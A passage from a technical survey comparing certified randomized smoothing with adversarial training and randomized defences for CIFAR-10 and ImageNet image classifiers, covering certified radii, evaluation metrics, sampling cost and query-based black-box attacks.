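No change within the L2 budget of 0.5 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The procedure needs so many copies because with 98 votes out of 100, the lower bound would be only 0.893 and the radius 0.31. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 here.

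An attacker who moves the ship image by the full 0.5 might leave "ship" with just 51% of the votes. It would still be the most likely class, but a system that samples only a few hundred copies could not establish that with enough confidence and would usually abstain. The certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot change the answer to another class, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force the system to abstain in this way.

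### The clean accuracy at each noise level

More noise increases the radius for a given share of votes but makes the image harder to recognise. If the ship's share fell to 88% at $\sigma = 0.5$, its radius would still grow to 0.58. If it fell to 60% at $\sigma = 1$, the radius would shrink to 0.24.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their base classifier removes the noise with one step of a diffusion model and then labels the result, an approach Carlini et al. proposed in 2023. The last four columns show certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

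| $\sigma$ | Clean (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 0.75 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 11.22 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 10.30 |

Clean accuracy is 8.2 points lower than that of RobustBench's undefended network (94.78%) at the lowest noise level and 46.8 points lower at the highest. The first row contains zeros because, with 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Even a unanimous vote could not certify a radius of 1.0.

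A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64/255, the noise level in the last row of Pinot and colleagues' results for noisy images. Their network had 82.4% clean accuracy using a single noisy copy of each image. The smoothed classifier is about four points more accurate, but it also uses a denoiser and a different network, so voting may account for only part of the gain.

### Training the smoothed classifier on attacks

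In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images and certified 43% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5. Later that year, Salman, Yang and colleagues raised this to about 58% in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They kept the same network architecture and certificate but trained on images that an attack had altered to fool the smoothed classifier.

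Their attack looks for the change that most reduces the average probability of the correct class over the noisy copies. If $F(x+\delta)_y$ is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class $y$ for an image $x$ with noise $\delta$, the attack maximises

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big] \quad\text{rather than}\quad \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[-\log F(x'+\delta)_y\big]$$

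over all images $x'$ within the budget. The expression on the right averages the losses of the separate copies, and Cohen and colleagues had found attacks based on it ineffective.

In a small example that suggests why, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Lowering the 0.001 to 0.0001 changes no vote, because the network already gets that copy wrong, but it raises the average loss by 1.15. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.4 could lose the correct class a vote, yet it raises the average loss by only 0.41. An attack on the average loss therefore wastes effort on copies that are already wrong. With the expression on the left, the same changes add 0.001 and 0.81, so the attack concentrates on the copy whose vote it can still change.

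In training, the program draws one to eight noise samples per image and uses them to estimate the gradient at each of the attack's two to ten steps. It then adds the same samples to the attacked image and updates the network on the resulting noisy copies. With eight samples and ten steps, this takes 88 forward and backward passes per image instead of one.

| L2 radius | Cohen (%) | Salman (%) | Salman, semi-supervised (%) |
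|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 40 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 |

The semi-supervised networks also learned from unlabelled images. Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, but its certified accuracies were noticeably lower. At a fixed noise level, training on attacks sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly.

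Each row of this table shows the best model for that radius, so a column does not describe a single classifier. Salman and colleagues chose the models from a grid of noise levels, attack budgets and other training settings. The results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* show how selecting the best model at each radius can be misleading. Its highest figures are 86.61% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 57.02% at radius 0.5 and 28.58% at radius 1.0. But the classifier with 86.61% clean accuracy certifies nothing at radius 1.0, and the one that certifies 28.58% has 73.49% clean accuracy. A defender who knows the attacker's budget can use the best entry for that radius, but also needs that same model's clean accuracy.

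### Recent results and noise chosen for each image

The 57.02% certified at radius 0.5 in 2025 is no higher than the best figures from 2019. The trade-off may still have improved, because the 2019 headline figures were given without clean accuracies. Certifying with 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 also lowers the 2025 figure somewhat.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* tries to improve the trade-off by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image, much as Sun and colleagues did for purification. An attacker might change the image so that the system picks a different noise level, and the proof has to account for this. The method therefore uses a second smoothed classifier to choose among 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies that choice as well. The noise level and the class each have a radius within which they stay the same, and the final radius is the smaller of the two.

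After fine-tuning, this system has 70.53% clean accuracy and certifies 45.27% of images at radius 0.5, 34.15% at 0.75 and 6.65% at 2.0. The best earlier method with adaptive noise had 76.51% clean accuracy and certified 39.15% at radius 0.5, so the new method certifies about six points more at that radius but has clean accuracy about six points lower. The new method beats a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 on clean accuracy and at every radius reported. For an attacker limited to radius 0.5, however, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.25 is better on both measures, with 86.61% clean and 57.02% certified accuracy. Adaptive noise is useful mainly when the same classifier has to cover small and large radii.

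### A proof beside a survived attack

One adversarially trained network on RobustBench's leaderboard for an L2 budget of 0.5 has 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy. It is more robust than the 2021 networks compared with purifiers above. The 20 defended models that Bunzel collected for this budget average 91.79% clean and 76.36% robust accuracy.

Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ gives 86.61% clean accuracy, 8.9 points below the adversarially trained network's 95.51%. The 30-point gap between their robust accuracy figures is not meaningful, because the network's 87.28% is an upper bound measured with attacks and the smoothed classifier's 57.02% is a lower bound from a proof. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy lies between 57.02% and its clean accuracy of 86.61%, while the adversarially trained network has no proven minimum.

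The certified figure can also be far below the classifier's true robustness. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer for every input, although its certified radius at one point is as close to zero as they like. The votes at that point aren't enough to establish that the classifier is constant.

A fair test would attack both defences or certify both. Attacking both would favour adversarial training here, provided that the AutoAttack figure holds. The smoothed classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 86.61%, which is below the adversarially trained model's 87.28% under AutoAttack, so these two models can be ranked without attacking the smoothed classifier. A smoothed classifier with less noise might have clean accuracy above 87.28%, and it would then have to be attacked to make the comparison.

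That attack would have to target the vote. Salman and colleagues' attack on Cohen and colleagues' models was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier when it used one noisy copy per gradient step, but it became stronger with more copies, up to about 128.

Comparing the two defences by certified accuracy favours smoothing. By 2019, exact methods for proving that a network is robust without added noise had not scaled beyond about 100,000 internal activations, and approximate methods often prove much less robustness than a network has. A large adversarially trained network might therefore have a certified accuracy near zero even if it were very robust. The defender could smooth this network instead, since the smoothing proof works for any base classifier. But the noise would lower its clean accuracy, and Salman and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would have smaller certified radii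 than a network trained for smoothing.

One defence is more robust than another if its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Salman and colleagues' certified accuracies were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack, and better attacks could only have widened the gap.

### From L-infinity to L2

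Most of the comparisons above used an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The largest change this budget allows has an L2 length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, so an L2 certificate with a larger radius covers every change within the budget. In 2019, Salman and colleagues certified about 24% of images at radius 1.75, while Cohen and colleagues certified 10%. The fine-tuned system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies 8.83%. These figures are far below the 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network at 8/255, but that accuracy was again measured with attacks rather than certificates.

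An L2 radius of 1.74 is sufficient but not necessary for robustness at 8/255, because it also covers changes that the L-infinity attacker cannot make, such as moving three values across their whole range from 0 to 255. The changes within the L-infinity budget form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest L2 ball containing this cube has about $10^{966}$ times its volume. An image can be safe throughout the cube even if some change elsewhere in the ball causes a misclassification.

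No proof that uses only the votes can close this gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same vote probabilities on the original image but a different winning class after the change. Certifying the whole cube when $R$ is less than the distance to its corners would need more information about the network, or a different kind of noise.

### Why the average radius can mislead

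Nandi and colleagues compared smoothing methods at equal clean accuracy by average certified radius, which reduces all the radii to one number. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can score well on this metric. A classifier that always answers "frog" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its votes on noisy copies of an image are always unanimous. With 100,000 copies, each frog image gets the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$, so the average over all images is $0.38\sigma$. At $\sigma = 2$ this is 0.76, which equals the highest average among the five training methods that Sun, Mao and colleagues compared at $\sigma = 0.5$.

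The measure also rewards improvements on easy images much more than on hard ones. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases a radius from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds the same $0.7\sigma$, even though it corrects a wrong answer. Images with $p_A$ below one half add nothing, so a training method can leave them misclassified without lowering its score.

Sun, Mao and colleagues find that methods with a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images do worse on hard images and have lower clean accuracy. To test whether neglecting hard images explains the higher averages, they discarded some hard images during training and showed the networks easy ones more often. These networks set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10.

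Even the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the number of noisy copies. One of the paper's examples, with two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$, compares a constant classifier with one that has $p_A = 0.9$ on every image. The constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

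Comparing models at equal clean accuracy, as Nandi and colleagues did, would exclude the classifier that always predicts "frog", but easy images would still get extra weight. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting how $p_A$ is distributed over the test set. For a comparison at a fixed budget, it is enough to report each model's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at that budget.

### What a certificate means for a single image

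Certified accuracy is measured on unattacked test images whose true classes are known. A deployed system does not know the true classes and cannot assume that its images are unaltered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that certificates do not yet imply security, because an altered image that is misclassified can also have a certificate. A certificate shows only that the predicted class stays the same for nearby images, not that it is correct or that the image is unaltered. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certified radii learn where adversarial examples cannot be, which helps them search elsewhere.

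Suppose the system classifies an image as "deer" with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker could have moved the image by at most 0.5, the system would also have classified the original as "deer". If the attacker moved it by 1.2, the original may have been a horse that the system classified correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker stays within the certified radius. They object to treating a certificate as evidence of a correct answer, or relying on it against changes it does not cover, such as rotations.

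Certified accuracy can still be used to compare defences, because the test fixes the attacker's budget and the true classes are known.

### The cost of sampling

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* needs 22.58 seconds per image with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 14.07 seconds for a fixed noise level. It ran on a newer card than Cohen and colleagues used, but with much larger networks. An adversarially trained network needs one pass per image.

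Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes less computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies of each image. But it abstained on 12% of unattacked images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes through the network. The method treats the network as approximately linear around the image to estimate how noise would spread the class scores, then draws random samples from this estimate instead of running the network on noisy images. The paper reports nearly ten times less computation per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

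This method's confidence bound covers chance variation in the samples, but the certificate also depends on how well the linear approximation matches the real network. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the approximation, but it is meant for small noise. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical L2 length of about 13.9 on a CIFAR-10 image, nearly 28 times the attacker's budget of 0.5. An independent check against ordinary sampling would help show whether the method's larger certificates are reliable.

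In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a weaker guarantee instead. A rule that takes little compute, such as a minimum confidence on one noisy copy, decides whether to approve an answer. They set the threshold on separate images so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs receive an approved answer that an attack has changed.

In an ImageNet test at radius 0.14, this rule cut the certification step from 1,950 passes to one. Choosing the class still took 50 passes, so the whole process was about 39 times faster. The system approved 56.11% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06%. When the system ran the full certificate on images the rule rejected, it approved 72.35% but was only 2.4 times faster.

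The 5% limit holds on average over inputs, so an approval guarantees nothing about an individual image. These approval rates therefore can't replace certified accuracy in a comparison. The five-point allowance is also larger than most of the clean-accuracy gaps between adversarial training and purification.

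## Comparing the two when the attacker can only query the model

A company that runs a classifier as an online service can keep the model's parameters private, so outsiders can attack it only through queries. Randomness hampers these attacks much more than it hampers PGD, and several randomised defences for this setting reportedly lose no more than a percentage point or two of clean accuracy.

### Searching with outputs alone

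If the service returns a score for each class, the attacker can track the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The network misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero. Square Attack changes a random square of the image, queries the network and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. NES makes many small random changes and uses the resulting score differences to estimate the gradient. SignHunter flips the direction of part of the perturbation and keeps the flips that help.

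Each of these attacks compares scores that differ only slightly, so a little noise can reverse the comparison. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.02, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the margin at every query. The attacker then misjudges the change 44% of the time. Averaging ten queries per image (a form of EOT) lowers the error rate to 33%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 8%. An ordinary user whose image has a margin of 0.9 would almost never notice the noise.

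*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each submitted image. In their analysis, the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's trial changes, so an attacker can respond by making larger changes. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) gave almost no protection against NES once the trial changes were equally large. Changes that are too large make the search inaccurate, which limits this response.

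Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many queries the attacker averages, and they conclude that averaging has limited effect. But because this is only an upper bound, the attacker's actual error could be much smaller.

### Noise in the features

The randomised feature defence of Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the output of one or more hidden layers at each query. It works on a trained network without retraining. The attacker's chance of misjudging a change grows with

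$$\frac{\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|_2^2}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the defender's noise, $\mu$ is the variance of the attacker's random change, and the gradients show how sensitive the margin $L$ is to the hidden features $h$ and to the image $x$. The second fraction rose when Nguyen and colleagues moved images one step towards misclassification, so the noise may interfere more as an attack progresses. They also calculate that noise in deeper layers misleads the attacker more than noise in the image for the same loss of clean accuracy.

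The analysis assumes that the noise leaves the average scores unchanged. Under that assumption, any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one on average, so the noise only makes adversarial examples harder to find.

Nguyen and colleagues compare defences at matched clean accuracy. They tune the noise until clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, nominally 2% or 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% or 2% on ImageNet, and then attack 1,000 images. The next table shows robust accuracy for a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 at the nominal 2% loss, where the actual loss was about 1.4 points. Every attack had 10,000 queries per image. "Averaged" attacks queried each trial image ten times, so they made a tenth as many trials.

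| Noise | Clean (%) | Square (%) | Square, averaged (%) | SignHunter (%) | SignHunter, averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.28 | 0.1 | | 0.3 | |
| In the image | 94.92 | 27.1 | 3.2 | 21.8 | 7.6 |
| In the features | 94.93 | 58.4 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 17.0 |

Feature noise is better than image noise in every column, but averaging lowers its robust accuracy under Square Attack by 35 points without extra queries. On a ResNet-50, feature noise had 52.8% robust accuracy under the plain attack and 21.1% under the averaged one, even though the averaged attack faced slightly more noise. Increasing the noise until the VGG19 had 93.58% clean accuracy raised robust accuracy by about four and a half points against each plain attack.

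### Random scaling of the scores

Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, leaves the image and the network alone. At each query it multiplies all the raw class scores, or logits, by the same random positive number $m$, drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the original probabilities of two classes, the new ones satisfy

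$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}.$$

Multiplying the raw scores by any positive $m$ changes the model's confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so clean accuracy does not change. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 2, the winner's probability is 73% for $m = 0.5$, 88% for $m = 1$ and over 99.9% for $m = 5$. An attacker who sees this probability rise can't tell whether the last change to the image was a bad one or $m$ happened to be large.

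Dashtbani and colleagues tested this defence and three others with Square Attack on a ResNet-18, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255. The attack ran for 1,000 steps and averaged the results of 1, 5 or 10 queries at each step, so it used up to 10,000 queries.

The reported figures are attack success rates. Some, such as 40.48%, do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 2,000, so the denominator is presumably the number of images that the network classified correctly before the attack. With that denominator, robust accuracy for the widest scaling range and ten queries is $95.53 \times (1 - 0.4253) = 54.9\%$. The last column of the table uses the same conversion, which is approximate because the clean accuracies come from other samples.

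| Defence | Clean (%) | Success, 1 query (%) | Success, 5 queries (%) | Success, 10 queries (%) | Robust accuracy, 10 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 95.53 | 40.48 | 50.50 | 55.48 | 42.5 |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 95.53 | 36.34 | 41.22 | 42.53 | 54.9 |
| Noise added to scores | 95.09 | 56.51 | 66.41 | 69.91 | 28.6 |
| Feature noise | 94.89 | 58.90 | 66.81 | 71.59 | 27.0 |
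| Image noise, 0.01 | 94.75 | 56.76 | 77.36 | 82.70 | 16.4 |
| Image noise, 0.02 | 92.09 | 57.01 | 67.19 | 74.17 | 23.8 |

Scaling looks by far the strongest defence here, but ten queries are too few to average out its randomness. In a further test on 1,000 images, averaging 25 queries raised the attack's success rate against the widest scaling range to 75.73%, which leaves about 23% robust accuracy. The successful attacks needed 889 queries on average, about eight times the 115 needed against the undefended network, where Square Attack always succeeded.

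Dashtbani and colleagues found that the plain attack's success rate hardly rose between 5,000 and 10,000 queries and took this as a sign of genuine robustness. The results with averaging suggest instead that the plain attack had become stuck. The measurements also vary more than expected. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 43.05% of a 1,000-image sample but on 53.0% of the full test set, and sampling error accounts for only about three points of that difference.

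Averaging may not be the best attack on this defence, because $m$ multiplies every raw score and an attacker can cancel it by taking a ratio. Suppose the raw scores are 3 for ship, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. The ship's lead over the truck is two thirds of its lead over the airplane whatever $m$ is, and this ratio falls to zero when the truck's score reaches the ship's. An attacker who tracks the ratio instead of the margin gets the same value every time for the same image, and could search as if there were no defence. One of the losses in AutoAttack already divides the margin by the spread of the top scores.

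In the paper's threat model, the attacker can see the scaled raw scores, but the paper's adaptive tests of the defence use only averaging. If the service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could do the same calculation with their logarithms, except where a large $m$ makes the smaller probabilities round to zero. Until someone runs this attack, 23% is best read as a loose upper bound.

### Adversarial training under the same attacks

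Qin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet-28 and their own defences with the same budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. They tuned the size of the trial changes and averaged 1, 5 or 10 queries, whichever worked best. One of the attack failure rates they report (92.3%) is higher than that network's clean accuracy (87.40%), so the rates must again have been calculated over correctly classified images only. The table gives the failure rates multiplied by clean accuracy. Fine-tuning here means briefly retraining the network on noisy images to make it tolerate more noise.

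| Defence | Clean (%) | NES (%) | Square (%) | SignHunter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 72.2 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| Image noise, 0.02 | 93.60 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 21.2 |
| Image noise, 0.05, fine-tuned | 92.40 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial training and image noise, 0.05 | 87.40 | 73.6 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

The fine-tuned network's clean accuracy is 2.92 points higher than the adversarially trained one's, but its lowest robust accuracy is 7.7 points lower. Neither noise-only defence reaches 42.6% robust accuracy, so there is no clean-accuracy gap to calculate at that level. Adding noise to the adversarially trained network lowers its clean accuracy by 2.08 points and raises its lowest robust accuracy by 21 points.

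Random Logit Scaling was tested against Square Attack with the same budget. When the attacker averages up to ten queries, it has higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network (95.53% against 89.48%) and higher robust accuracy (54.9% against 44.7%). With 25 queries, its robust accuracy is about 21 points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Averaging does not help against the adversarially trained network, which returns the same scores every time. The two results come from different architectures, but the change from 10 to 25 queries is large enough to determine which defence is more robust.

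Dong and colleagues compared the two defences at a perturbation budget of 0.05, with up to 20,000 queries. Under NES, the randomised defence they tested, random self-ensemble, had 79.7% robust accuracy, against 65.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Under NATTACK, which learns a distribution of altered images instead of estimating a gradient, both had 48.6%. With robustness equal under NATTACK, the adversarially trained network had 87.3% clean accuracy, 1.2 points more than the randomised one's 86.1%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the white-box results at 8/255, because a budget of 0.05 is about 60% larger.

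Adversarial training has also improved since these tests. A white-box attacker can produce any change that a query-only attacker can, so white-box robustness carries over to query attacks. If AutoAttack's figure holds, Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network has at least 73.71% robust accuracy against any query attack at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 with random scaling is 1.85 points more accurate on clean images, but none of the tests of noise or scaling suggests comparable protection.

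### Relying on the attacker's ignorance

For a service that never releases its model, forcing attackers to make more queries has some value. Making eight times as many queries costs more and leaves a longer query history. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that systems which look for suspicious query histories limit how many queries an attacker can make. If such a system blocks users after a few hundred similar images, a defence that only slows the search may be enough. Noise and scaling also avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training.

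Scaling never changes the predicted label, so it does nothing against an attack that uses only that label rather than the scores, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. Nguyen and colleagues tested such an attack, SignFlip, on a ResNet-50 protected by AAA, an earlier defence that alters scores without changing the label. Accuracy under attack was 20.4%, compared with 20.5% for the undefended network.

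Noise in the image can change the label too, and in the same test it left 85.5% accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports that four label-only attacks that repeated each query ten times succeeded on only 12% to 35% of CIFAR-10 images, even with 100,000 queries. So image noise slightly lowers clean accuracy but gives some protection that scaling lacks.

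AAA's reported robustness can also fall sharply once attackers adapt. The defence bends the margin into a wavy curve, so a search that follows it downhill ends up in a dip. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker reverse direction whenever progress stalled, AAA's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10 and raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

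Parameters can leak to an attacker who could previously only query the model, and transfer attacks don't need them. Qin and colleagues don't test transfer attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues leave them to future work. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the accuracy of random self-ensemble fell from 48.6% to 23.5% when the attacker had white-box access, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 48.3%. Carlini and colleagues' rule against secret defences is meant to avoid this risk.

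Scaling can also make a model's confidence less reliable, which clean accuracy does not measure. With the widest range, the average gap between the ResNet-18's confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points, which matters to users who act only on confident answers. If only the label matters, a defender could apply scaling to an adversarially trained network. Scaling does not change the predicted classes, so the network would keep all its clean accuracy and its existing robustness, even if an attacker later found a way to cancel the scaling.
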